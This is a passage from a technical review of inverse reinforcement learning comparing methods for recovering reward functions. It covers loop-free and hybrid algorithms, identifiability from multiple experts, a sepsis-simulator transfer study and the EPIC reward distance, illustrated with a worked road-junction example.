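The existing methods included AIRL, IQ-Learn, ML-IRL and the offline version of ML-IRL. CLARE is another offline method that learns a model of the dynamics. ValueDICE matches the expert's occupancy measure without a separate round of reinforcement learning. DIFO and DRAIL are versions of GAIL that build the discriminator from a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to remove noise.

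Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the learned and true rewards on the same sample of states and actions. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, while Spearman's correlation uses only the rankings. Both equal 1 for a perfect match and are around 0 when there is no relationship.

| Method | Hours, smallest maze | Hours, kitchen | Average Pearson | Average Spearman |
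|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free method | 0.43 | 1.87 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| AIRL | 1.38 | 9.55 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| DRAIL | 1.70 | 3.33 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DIFO | 2.47 | 7.40 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Offline ML-IRL | 3.09 | 6.83 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| ValueDICE | 4.66 | 5.91 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| CLARE | 5.86 | 7.80 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| IQ-Learn | 6.88 | 13.72 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| ML-IRL | 9.76 | 18.42 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

### Hours at equal throughput

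Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) write in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that methods like IQ-Learn need less computation because they learn only a Q-function, while methods like ML-IRL learn a reward that copes better with new dynamics. From this, one might expect IQ-Learn to be fast but inaccurate. One might also expect a single-loop method to give an accurate reward in less time than a nested loop.

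The 2026 results fit that description. IQ-Learn took between 10% and 30% less time than ML-IRL on every task, but only offline ML-IRL had lower average correlations than IQ-Learn. Despite its single loop, ML-IRL took longer than any other method on the smallest maze, the large maze, the kitchen, the pen and the block. On the smallest maze, AIRL took a seventh of ML-IRL's time, and its average accuracy was similar.

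Chen and colleagues timed every method over the same number of steps, where a step is one simulator move for online methods and one recorded move for offline methods. These hours therefore mostly reflect how much computation a method does per step, rather than how long it needs to learn a good reward. A method that finished learning after a tenth of the steps would still be timed over all of them. The computation per step may have little to do with a method's loops. For example, ML-IRL and IQ-Learn usually run on soft actor-critic, which updates its networks after almost every move, while AIRL's original optimiser updates only after collecting a large batch.

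The results also do not show how much time a single loop saves over a nested one, because none of the nine methods solves the whole control problem for each candidate reward, as Rust's and Ziebart's methods did. Chen and colleagues describe AIRL as nested, but it alternates small updates of the policy and the discriminator.

### What a correlation can miss

These correlations are an imperfect measure of accuracy, as the junction in the three-state problem shows. The old layout has four state-action pairs: turning a at S, turning b at S, finishing at X and finishing at Y. The true reward for them is 0, 0, 2 and 0, and the rival reward is 2, 0, 0 and 0, so their Pearson correlation is −0.33. The shaped reward, which gives the 2 on arrival at X, has the same four values as the rival reward on the old layout, so its correlation with the true reward is also −0.33. But after the rebuilding, the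 shaped reward works as well as the true reward, while the rival reward fails.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Chen and colleagues also trained new policies on the learned rewards in the mazes and the kitchen. The loop-free method's reward had nearly the same Pearson correlation on the smallest maze (0.83) as on the largest (0.84), but the new policies reached the goal in 98% of runs on the smallest and only 31% on the largest. Part of that gap is probably because the largest maze is harder to learn with any reward.

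For the pen and the block, Chen and colleagues tested whether each reward could be used to distinguish good runs from bad ones. Offline ML-IRL's reward was right 43% of the time on the block, which is worse than guessing.

All these tests used the original environment's dynamics, so they provide little evidence about transfer to new dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, for a soft-optimal expert, the logarithm of the policy, used as a reward, gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward, provided that the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. In principle, a reward made from a perfect clone could therefore pass the retraining test in the mazes, although it would be useless if the walls moved.

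### Recovering the reward without a loop

The new method avoids the loop by never training a policy on a candidate reward. It starts from a diffusion policy, a form of behaviour cloning that adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains a network to remove it. In doing so, the network learns which way to change an action to make it more typical of the expert. That direction is the slope of log π(a | s) with respect to the action. For a soft-optimal expert, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and V doesn't depend on the action, so

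$$\nabla_a \log\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a driver's steering angle at a bend follows a bell curve with a mean of 10° and a standard deviation of 2°. At 12° the slope of log π is −(12 − 10)/2² = −0.5 per degree, so the Q-value also falls by 0.5 per degree there. Matching the slopes at every angle a gives Q = −(a − 10)²/8 plus an unknown constant for that bend.

The method then has three stages, each of which runs once:

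1. Fit a Q-network whose slopes match those of the diffusion policy, and which rates the expert's actions above slightly altered ones by a set margin. Compute the soft value V from it.
2. Estimate the missing number for each state, called the offset, and add it to Q. Then compute V again.
3. Train a reward network to predict Q(s, a) − βV(s′), as the soft Bellman equation requires.

Besides the expert's demonstrations, the method needs recordings of a reference policy, for example one that acts at random.

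Without the second stage, the Q-values would compare actions within a state correctly but could be wrong by a different amount in each state. Adding an offset b(s) to Q and V changes the reward by b(s) − βb(s′), which is potential shaping with Φ = −b. Chen and colleagues therefore can't infer the offset from the expert's behaviour. Instead, they choose the one that minimises the squared rewards plus a small penalty on the offset, and they set Q to zero once a task has ended.

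IQ-Learn's penalty follows nearly the same rule. At the junction, that rule selects the even split between turn and street, which has a correlation of 0.58 with the true reward. The loop-free method's higher correlations in the six tasks may come from better estimates of Q, but its rule for the offset does not favour the expert's true reward.

When Chen and colleagues left out the offset, performance fell on the tasks they tested. Potential shaping doesn't change the best policy in the same environment, so the offset probably helps by making the reward easier to learn from.

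*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proposes another method without a loop, GenPQR, which makes the choice explicit. It estimates the policy by classification, solves one linear Bellman equation for a Q-function, and computes the reward from that. The analyst must specify a weighted average of the rewards in each state, but can sometimes get it from separate records of the average immediate outcome in each state under the expert's policy. The offset then comes from data instead of a convention. In an experiment with 20 possible actions, GenPQR with such records recovered the reward more accurately than anchor-action methods that used the behaviour alone.

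### The loop-free method's scores

The loop-free method took 0.43 hours on the smallest maze, or 0.28 hours if its diffusion policy was already trained. Across the six tasks, it was 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative. Its average correlations of 0.77 and 0.85 were the highest of the nine methods, and it ranked first on five of the six tasks by each measure.

However, Chen and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, and published scores for GAIL and IQ-Learn on simulated robots differ greatly depending on who ran them. Chen and colleagues also give no margins of error for the correlations. The method is sensitive to the margin in its first stage: halving it cut the success rate on the smallest maze from 98% to 57%, and doubling it cut the rate to 61%. The reported training hours exclude the search for a good margin. The method also performed worse with only half or a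 quarter of the demonstrations.

### Starting from the expert's states

Other researchers keep the loop but make the policy search inside it easier. Suppose a run has 20 steps with two actions at each, and only one of the roughly one million possible endings earns a reward. A learner that always starts from the beginning may have to try most of them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that in such cases the number of interactions standard IRL needs grows exponentially with the length of the run.

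Their solution is to start the learner from states that the expert visited. In one version, the learner starts one step before the expert's ending, where it needs two tries to find the better action. It then starts two steps before the ending, uses what it has learned for the last step, and continues backwards in this way. In the example, this takes 40 tries instead of a million.

In general, the interactions needed per round grow only with the cube of the run's length, but the learner's shortfall can grow with the square of the length, as in the standard bound for cloning. Swamy and colleagues therefore also propose FILTER, which mixes these restarts with ordinary starts. It found good policies faster than the same method without restarts on four of five simulated tasks.

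Restarts require a simulator that can begin in any state, which a real robot can't do. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) finds that when a learner can't represent the expert's policy exactly, it does better if the restarts also cover the states that its best available policy would visit.

### Mixing in the expert's data

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) presents two algorithms that avoid restarts in the real environment. HyPE trains the policy on a mixture of the expert's recorded moves and the learner's own. HyPER also learns a model of the dynamics and restarts the learner inside that model.

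In the theory behind HyPE and HyPER, Ren and colleagues prove that the learner only has to earn about as much as the expert, on average, over the rewards the algorithm tries, rather than find the best policy for each one. If the reward updates also keep finding the differences between learner and expert, the learner will earn about as much as the expert under the true reward. HyPE's guarantee needs further assumptions about the problem and the Q-network, and HyPER's depends on how accurate the learned model is.

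On simulated robots with 64 demonstrations, both reached expert-level performance with less practice than FILTER and IQ-Learn. On a harder task, in which a four-legged robot crosses a large maze, FILTER scored zero and HyPER beat cloning.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that simply adding the expert's moves to the learner's training data, labelled with high rewards, may not reduce exploration much. The learner may still have to try other paths to find out that they are worse than the expert's. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also uses the expert's next action to estimate the value of the states in the recordings. It reports much faster learning on simulated robots but leaves the theory to future work.

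### A good policy from a reward that can't be reused

Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantees, those for restarts and hybrid training cover the reward that the policy earns, not the accuracy of the learned reward. Suppose the expert drives to the bakery and the learner has been driving to the post office. If the learned reward is 1 for the bakery, 2 for the bank and 0 for the post office, the expert correctly scores higher than the learner. Guided by the expert's data, the learner may switch to the bakery and match the expert. But a new learner that optimised the same reward from scratch would drive to the bank.

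Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that this kind of failure is common. They took rewards learned by a GAIL-like method with small policy updates and trained new policies on them in the same environment. The new policies scored below zero on Ant and stopped improving well short of the expert on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. A nested loop, unlike one with small policy updates, trains a policy to completion on every candidate reward, which is a reason to expect its final reward to work for training a new policy.

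To fix this, they keep the small updates but train several discriminators on the runs of all past policies, not just the latest one, average the discriminators' rewards, and occasionally restart the policies from scratch. Policies retrained on the resulting reward did much better, though training was still slow on some robots. Sapora and colleagues therefore add potential shaping and search for the version that makes retraining fastest. The search tests 64 candidates in each of 300 generations, or 19,200 partial training runs, so it is practical only with a fast simulator.

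Reward shaping could reportedly be combined with restarts and hybrid training, because those methods speed up the policy search under any given reward but don't make the reward easier to learn from. When the robots' limb lengths were changed, policies retrained on the shaped reward outperformed both cloned policies and policies retrained without shaping.

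## Experts observed under several dynamics

The rival reward at the junction fits the driver's trips because all of them took place on the old layout. Suppose the analyst records the same driver again after the council has rebuilt the junction. The driver now takes action a on 11.9% of trips. As before, d is the reward for taking a instead of b, and h is the reward for street X over street Y. The old layout gave d + h = 2, and the new one gives

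$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid S)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(b\mid S)}=d-h=-2$$

Adding the two equations gives d = 0, and subtracting them gives h = 2. The driver therefore values X at 2 more than Y and doesn't care which way the car turns. The rival reward (d = 2, h = 0) predicts action a on 88.1% of trips under both layouts, so the new recordings rule it out.

Two equations still leave two of the four rewards undetermined. The analyst could add 10 to each street's reward, and nothing would change on either layout, because every trip visits exactly one street. The error would matter if the council built a link road from X to Y. The driver, who gets nothing from Y, would be indifferent between stopping at X and driving on. A learner with the inflated rewards would almost always drive on to collect another 10 points.

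### Conditions for two experts

A single expert's policy leaves one free number v(s) for each state. If two experts share a reward but face different dynamics or discount factors, the formula for the rewards that fit must give the same answer for both:

$$\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\beta_1\sum_{s'}p_1(s'\mid s,a)\,v_1(s')=\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+v_2(s)-\beta_2\sum_{s'}p_2(s'\mid s,a)\,v_2(s')$$

With n states and k actions, this is a system of n × k equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, the system determines the reward up to a constant. They differ enough when the only way to change v₁ and v₂ and keep both sides equal is to add constants. The result assumes that the experts are soft-optimal with a known entropy weight, and that the analyst knows both policies and both sets of dynamics exactly. If the system has no solution, the experts don't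 share a reward or the model of them is wrong.

Different discount factors can be enough to separate the reward for the turn from the reward for the street, even on the same roads. Suppose the driver collects the reward for the street one step after the turn, so the preference for a on the old layout is d + βh. A patient driver with β = 0.9 has a preference of 1.8 and takes a on 86% of trips. An impatient driver with β = 0.5 has a preference of 1 and takes it on 73%. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4h = 0.8, so h = 2 and d = 0 again. If both drivers only liked turning left, patience would make no difference. But the analyst has to know both discount factors, and Rust's bus data showed that choices alone may reveal little about them.

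A deadline can have a similar effect. Cao and colleagues show that one expert can be enough to recover the reward if the reward stays the same over time, the task ends at a known step with a known final reward, and the expert's actions sufficiently vary the time spent in each state. The expert's behaviour changes as the end approaches, and these changes provide the additional equations needed to identify the reward. A deadline doesn't help in the junction example because the driver reaches S only at the start of a trip.

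### A test that a computer can run

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a calculation. Write P¹ₐ and P²ₐ for the matrices of state-to-state probabilities under action a in the two environments, and I for the identity matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

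$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\beta_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\beta_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\beta_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\beta_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

The rank counts the independent equations. It can't reach 2n, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour.

Two environments don't seem to need to differ much to pass the test. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and all of them passed. So did a pair of 10-by-10 grids that differed only in how often a random move replaced the agent's chosen one, which was 40% of the time in one grid and 20% in the other.

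The test always fails if the state includes something that evolves on its own, such as the weather. Suppose an analyst adds 10 points to the reward in every rainy state. The driver can't influence the rain, so the bonus favours no action over any other, however wet or dry the climate. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward in such a problem can't be identified from any number of experts. The result applies to many economic models, where firms respond to demand or productivity shocks they don't control.

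The failure may not matter, since the bonus for rain is just as irrelevant in any new climate. Rolland and colleagues therefore derive another rank condition, for transfer to a particular new environment. Every reward that fits the observed experts works in that environment if and only if watching another expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward.

In one experiment, experts moved through a grid where the wind, which is part of the state, pushes the agent one extra step. After four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added no information. The reward was still not identifiable, but the recovered reward produced the right policy under a new wind pattern. In a model of a firm choosing how much to invest, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification. Observing two firms facing different volatility was still enough to predict behaviour at a much higher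 volatility. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities made it fully identifiable.

### Why passing the test is not enough

A rank is a whole number, so even a tiny difference between two environments can raise it to the required value. Suppose that instead of swapping the streets, the council carries out minor roadworks that make each action lead to the wrong street on 5% of trips. The driver's preference for a is then d + 0.9h = 1.8. With exact data, this equation and d + h = 2 still determine d and h.

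With 1,000 recorded trips on each layout, the measured preferences have standard errors of about 0.1. The analyst finds h by subtracting one preference from the other and dividing by 0.1, which magnifies the errors tenfold. The standard error of h is then about 1.3, compared with 0.07 if the council had swapped the streets. Matching that precision would take about 370 times as many trips.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the learner recovers a reward with the wrong sign. The example has two states, and only state 1 has a reward. In one environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the expert acts at random and the negative of the true reward fits its behavior perfectly. In the other, one action in state 0 has a very small effect on the next state.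 That effect is enough to pass the rank test, but the expert still acts almost at random, and the negative reward fits almost as well as the true one.

In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to leave state 1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1, the expert would leave about 34% of the time, and a learner with the negative reward would leave about 64% of the time.

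Cao and colleagues had already warned that the equations need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data don't cause large errors in the solution. Rolland and colleagues also give a safety margin for the rank test when the dynamics are estimated, but it doesn't cover errors in the estimated policies, which cause the problems in both examples.

### Measuring the angle between two environments

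The rewards that fit one expert exactly form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, that contains the true reward. A second expert gives another flat set that also contains it. With finite data, each set widens into a slab. If the slabs cross at a wide angle, their overlap is small. If they are nearly parallel, the overlap is long, and rewards far from the true one fit both experts almost exactly.

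Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to sets with more dimensions. Let U₁ and U₂ contain the changes to the reward that leave each expert's behaviour unchanged. The principal angles satisfy

$$\cos\theta_i=\max_{u\in U_1,\;w\in U_2}\;u\cdot w$$

where u and w have length 1 and are perpendicular to the directions already used for the smaller angles. The smallest angle, θ₁, is always zero, because both sets include adding a constant to every reward. The rank test only checks that θ₂ is not zero.

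Suppose each expert comes within ε̂ of the best possible score under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an agent trained on that reward then falls short by at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

in any environment with the same states and actions. Here η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and the entropy bonus. Reducing θ₂ from 90° to 10° makes the bound 66 times larger.

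The swapped junction has angles of 0°, 0° and 90°, and the junction with minor roadworks has angles of 0°, 0° and 3°. Each has an extra zero because the value of the streets relative to S is unknown. The guarantee for every possible environment therefore doesn't apply to either junction, as the link road showed.

With only one expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still guarantee transfer to environments close to the expert's. If the fit is perfect, the shortfall is at most 2D² sin²(θ_max)/η, where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics and D is the greatest distance between two candidate rewards. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's impossibility result because the guarantee allows a small loss. Also, when the change in dynamics is small, their proof requires very large rewards, which the limit D rules out.

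The guarantees are of little help in deciding how much data to collect. With a discount factor of 0.9, four actions, rewards of at most 1 and an entropy weight of 1, the two-expert bound allows the fitting error to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and cover the worst case.

In their experiments, the angle θ₂ predicted which rewards would transfer. They recorded two experts on a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and varied the wind's strength. Stronger winds made the environments more different and increased θ₂. The learned reward was then closer to the true one and worked better both in a south wind and on a windless grid with rearranged controls. The smallest dataset had 1,000 demonstrations from each expert, which would be hard to collect from a person.

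### Choosing where to watch the expert

If demonstrations are hard to get and environments are easy to change, the learner can choose the most informative environment for each demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, can change an object's weight more easily than find another hour of a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues give a method for choosing from a fixed list of environments.

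The method measures how much an expert's behaviour in each environment would change if the reward changed slightly. At the junction, each trip on the old layout gives information only about d + h, and each trip on the swapped layout only about d − h. Suppose the data contain ten trips on the old layout and one on the swapped layout. Another trip on the old layout would add a tenth to the information about d + h, while another on the swapped layout would double the information about d − h. The method therefore selects the swapped layout for the next trip.

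The calculation depends on the reward, which the learner doesn't know yet, so the method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up phase, watch the expert in each environment in turn, then estimate the reward.
2. In the active phase, use the current estimate to find the environment that would add the most information relative to what the data already contain. Watch the expert there, update the estimate and repeat.

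The method estimates the reward by matching the expert's feature totals, as in maximum-entropy IRL, but it first removes noise caused by chance events. This noise would otherwise affect parts of the reward that the expert's behaviour can't reveal in that environment.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the shortfall in the worst environment on the list falls in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds. The rate depends on the number of independent quantities in the reward that behaviour can reveal, not on the length of the list. For environments not on the list, the bound has an extra term for parts of the reward that matter there but no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce this term.

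### What the simulations found

In one series of experiments, each problem had 20 states, five actions and ten environments to choose from. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested the results in 1,000 new environments. The scores below are the worst shortfall across those new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs, so lower is better. In the "even" sets, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, while the "uneven" sets included some environments that were much more unusual than others.

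| Method | Environments observed | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | Several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Earlier environment-design method | Several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME (imitation only) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
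| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

Cloning beat IRL when both learned from only one environment, which is evidence that recovering a reward doesn't always help with new dynamics. One likely reason is that the experiment gave every pair of state and action its own random reward. Some of the expert's preferences were therefore for the actions themselves, much as a driver might simply like turning left, and a clone keeps those preferences when the dynamics change.

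On the even sets, the variety of environments mattered more than whether the method recovered a reward. RIME, which trains one policy to imitate experts in several environments, had a shortfall about a quarter as large as that of IRL from a single environment. IRL from several environments did better still. But on the uneven sets, watching the expert in each environment in turn was barely better than cloning the expert in just one, so the benefit of IRL there came mostly from choosing the environments well.

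The other experiments used 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid, with rewards for waiting at any of three goals. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the shortfall that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100, hence the paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations. The theorem doesn't cover this version. The two-phase method, which used a third of its demonstrations for the warm-up, caught up after about 60.

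The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same.

The theorem doesn't explain these savings, because its guarantee is better than the one for taking environments in turn only if the list has more environments than there are quantities that behaviour can reveal. In a nearly open maze of 49 squares with five actions, behaviour can reveal almost 200 quantities, and there were only 100 mazes. The random problems had just ten environments and many more than ten unknowns.

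Using fewer demonstrations also takes more computation. Each new estimate took 100 reward updates, and every update required solving the control problem again for each different environment in the data. With 50 mazes, that is 5,000 solutions per estimate. This is easy on a small grid but would be impractical for most robots. Villin and colleagues suggest replacing each solution with a single policy improvement, which would turn the method into a single loop.

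### When the assumptions fail

Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their experiments, each pair of state and action had its own feature, so any reward could be written this way. A larger problem would need fewer features than pairs, and those features might omit something the expert cares about. They don't analyse that case, but propose learning the features with a neural network in future work.

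They also assume that they know how noisy the expert is, and they analyse the effect of getting this wrong. An expert who is half as noisy as the learner assumes behaves exactly like one with the assumed noise and rewards twice as large, so the learner recovers a reward twice as large as the true one. The resulting loss is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in the noise level, so a small error does little harm, but more demonstrations won't remove that harm. The same analysis covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task, provided one mistaken reward explains the expert's behaviour in every environment.

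That condition might often fail with people. Suppose the driver at the rebuilt junction still turns left half the time out of habit. The new equation is d − h = 0, which together with d + h = 2 gives d = 1 and h = 1. The analyst concludes that the driver likes turning left as much as visiting X, although the driver only needed time to get used to the new layout.

Recording a different driver on each layout is even riskier. If the driver on the new layout prefers Y by 2 points, they take action a on 88.1% of trips. The equations become d + h = 2 and d − h = 2, and their solution is the rival reward, which fits both drivers' choices perfectly but is wrong for both drivers. The mistake can't be detected from these data because the junction has only two actions, which leaves no extra equation to check the solution against.

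### How often real data vary in the right way

None of these studies measured how often real records contain the variation their methods need, and all their experiments were simulated. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert whose environment changes over time, especially in economics and finance, where conditions change constantly. The expert's reward function would have to stay the same while the dynamics changed substantially, and the expert would need time to adapt. The analyst would also have to know the dynamics before and after the change.

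These conditions are hard to meet. In Rust's bus records, for example, the newer buses and the 1975 buses had different costs, so comparing them changes the reward as well as the dynamics. Road networks are more promising, since the same people keep driving as roads close and reopen. But the remaining ambiguity in the reward is mostly harmless for predicting routes on existing roads.

Deliberate variation in dynamics is easier to find in robotics, where researchers can change a robot's load or a surface's friction and ask the same operator to repeat the task. The disabled-ant experiments could have provided similar data by also training an expert on the damaged ant, but they were designed to do without one.

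## A sepsis simulator and the effect of reward errors

A reward learned from limited recordings almost always contains errors, but some errors affect the learner's decisions much more than others. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors and the resulting decisions in a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

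The simulator has 128 states. At each of 20 steps, a doctor decides whether to give each of three treatments (antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure), which makes eight possible actions. Hao and colleagues created an expert by computing a soft-optimal policy for a reward of 1 when the patient is ready for discharge and −1 when at least two physiological measurements are abnormal.

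The learner sees the expert's choices in one version of the simulator (the source) and must choose treatments in another (the target), for which it has 25,000 recorded episodes without rewards. The dynamics differ only slightly, with 1.5% of the probability moving to different next states for an average state and action. The discount factor rises from 0.95 to 0.975, and the weight on the entropy bonus, called the temperature, falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.2 or 0.05. At a temperature of 0.05, the best policy's most likely action has a probability of 84% on average.

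Since many rewards fit the expert's behavior equally well, Hao and colleagues use "no treatment" as an anchor action and give the learner that action's reward in every state. They define the true reward using the same anchor, so the experiment can't show the effect of a wrong anchor.

### Modular and coupled transfer

The modular method learns the reward first and then plans with it. Its first stage looks for a function q₁ that satisfies a Bellman equation for the source:

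$$q_1(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\beta_1\sum_{s'}p_1(s'\mid s,a)\,q_1(s',a_0)$$

Here a₀ is "no treatment" and g(s) is its known reward. The reward of every other action follows by subtraction:

$$r(s,a)=q_1(s,a)-q_1(s,a_0)+g(s)$$

The second stage treats this reward as correct and solves the soft Bellman equation for the target, using the new dynamics, discount factor and temperature.

In the modular method, any error left from the first stage carries over into the reward. Suppose one of the source values, x, has to satisfy x = 1 + 0.9x, so the right answer is 10, but training stops at x = 9. The method then uses 9, and the reward is off by 1. This is a first-order error, meaning that it grows in proportion to the first-stage error.

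The error can be repaired because the two sides of the equation differ at x = 9 by 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = 0.1. Dividing this gap by 1 − 0.9 gives the missing amount, 1.

The coupled method solves the source and target equations in a single search. Both methods penalise violations of each equation, but in the coupled method the penalties on the source equation also depend on how much each violation would distort the target values. Hao and colleagues prove that, near the right answer, this has the same effect as adding the missing 1.

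Coupling can't correct mistakes in the estimated dynamics. If the estimate from the recordings is 0.89 instead of 0.9, the corrected value is 1/(1 − 0.89) ≈ 9.09, and a modular method that finished its first stage would get the same answer. Hao and colleagues also warn that the coupled method solves a larger problem and won't always do better on a given dataset.

### Large value errors with little effect on treatment

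The scores below are averages over 100 runs at a temperature of 0.05, with only 2,500 source episodes. The "Coupled-Offset" variant starts from the modular solution and learns corrections to both stages together. Regret is how much less the learner's policy earns than the best policy, counting both reward and entropy bonus.

| Measure | Modular | Coupled | Coupled-Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in target state values, all states weighted equally | 83.38 | 6.74 | 6.42 |
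| Squared error in target action values, weighted by the data | 5.41 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Squared error in the reward, weighted by the data | 5.63 | 4.76 | 18.62 |
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

Coupling removed 92% of the error in state values but less than 2% of the regret. Hao and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the error in state values into two parts. Misjudging the value of the chosen treatments accounts for 82.74 of the modular method's error, while choosing treatments that differ from the best policy's accounts for 0.016. The second part is about the same for all three methods. If a learner overvalues every treatment in a state by 9, its squared error there is 81, but it still picks the right treatment.

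Coupled-Offset has over three times the modular method's reward error, yet lower regret. This is because of the anchor action, "no treatment". An error in its q₁ shifts the rewards of all seven other actions in that state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how they compare with one another. The error could still affect whether to treat at all, or make the state look too attractive from other states. But Coupled-Offset takes its policy from the target values it learned jointly, not from planning separately on the reward, so its low regret doesn't show that the reward would work in a third environment.

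The coupled methods kept their advantage when Hao and colleagues made the change in dynamics about six times as large. The advantage narrowed as source data increased. Removing a penalty that keeps q₁ small left the coupled methods with accurate target values and competitive regret, but made their rewards much less accurate.

It's unclear how much of this would matter in practice. The source equation here is a linear system with 1,024 unknowns, which a computer can solve exactly where the recordings cover the necessary states and actions. An exact solution would leave no first-order error for coupling to remove. Coupling should be more useful with large neural networks, which rarely satisfy the equation exactly, but the study tested none. It also didn't test a cloned policy, which might have done well under such a small change in dynamics, at least at the higher temperatures.

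### Why the usual measures disagree

Squared error depends on the scale of the reward, which often doesn't affect decisions. At the junction in the three-state problem, the true reward for street X is 2. A learner that always takes the action it estimates to be best would choose correctly if it estimated this reward as 20, a squared error of 324. It would choose wrongly if it estimated the reward as −0.1, a squared error of only 4.41. A correlation ignores scale, but it can still penalise harmless potential shaping.

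Regret measures how much the learner loses, but only in the test environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C. A learner that ranks them A, C, B has no regret while A is available. If A becomes unavailable, the learner chooses C, the worst option. Measuring regret also requires training a policy, and that policy may do badly for reasons other than the reward.

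For medical decisions, the goal may be to learn the reward itself. In *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) model a doctor's reward as a weighted sum of predicted tumour volume and predicted side effects. They interpret a larger weight on tumour volume as a sign of more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used such weights to compare its doctors could draw false conclusions if the weights were wrong, even if regret was low. The comparison also requires tumour volume and side effects to be on comparable scales.

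### A distance that ignores shaping

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between rewards called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It takes two steps and needs no policy training. The first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\beta R(s',A,U')-R(s,A,U')-\beta R(U,A,U')\big]$$

where A is a random action and U and U′ are independently drawn random states. If someone shapes R with a potential, the extra terms cancel it. The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition.

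The junction is small enough to do this by hand. Recall that the true reward gives 2 for finishing at X, the shaped reward gives 2 for arriving there, and the rival reward gives 2 for taking action a at S. With no discounting, and equal weight on the two actions and on the four states (S, X, Y and the end of the trip), the first step gives:

| Move | Occurs on | True | Shaped | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
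| a from S to X | old layout | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| b from S to Y | old layout | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| a from S to Y | new layout | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| b from S to X | new layout | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.25 |

The true and shaped rewards are now identical, so their distance is 0, although their raw correlation was −0.33. The distance between the true and rival rewards is 0 on the two old moves, 1 on the two new ones, and 0.71 on all four. An analyst who used only recordings from the old layout could therefore conclude that the rival reward was perfect.

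Gleave and colleagues prove that the EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much a learner can lose by optimising one instead of the other, even under new dynamics, provided the coverage distribution includes the moves that matter. The limit is very loose. For a problem as large as the sepsis simulator, with a discount factor of 0.95 and equal coverage of every conceivable move, the general formula allows a loss of about 42 million times the distance when rewards have a typical size of 1.

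### The maze again

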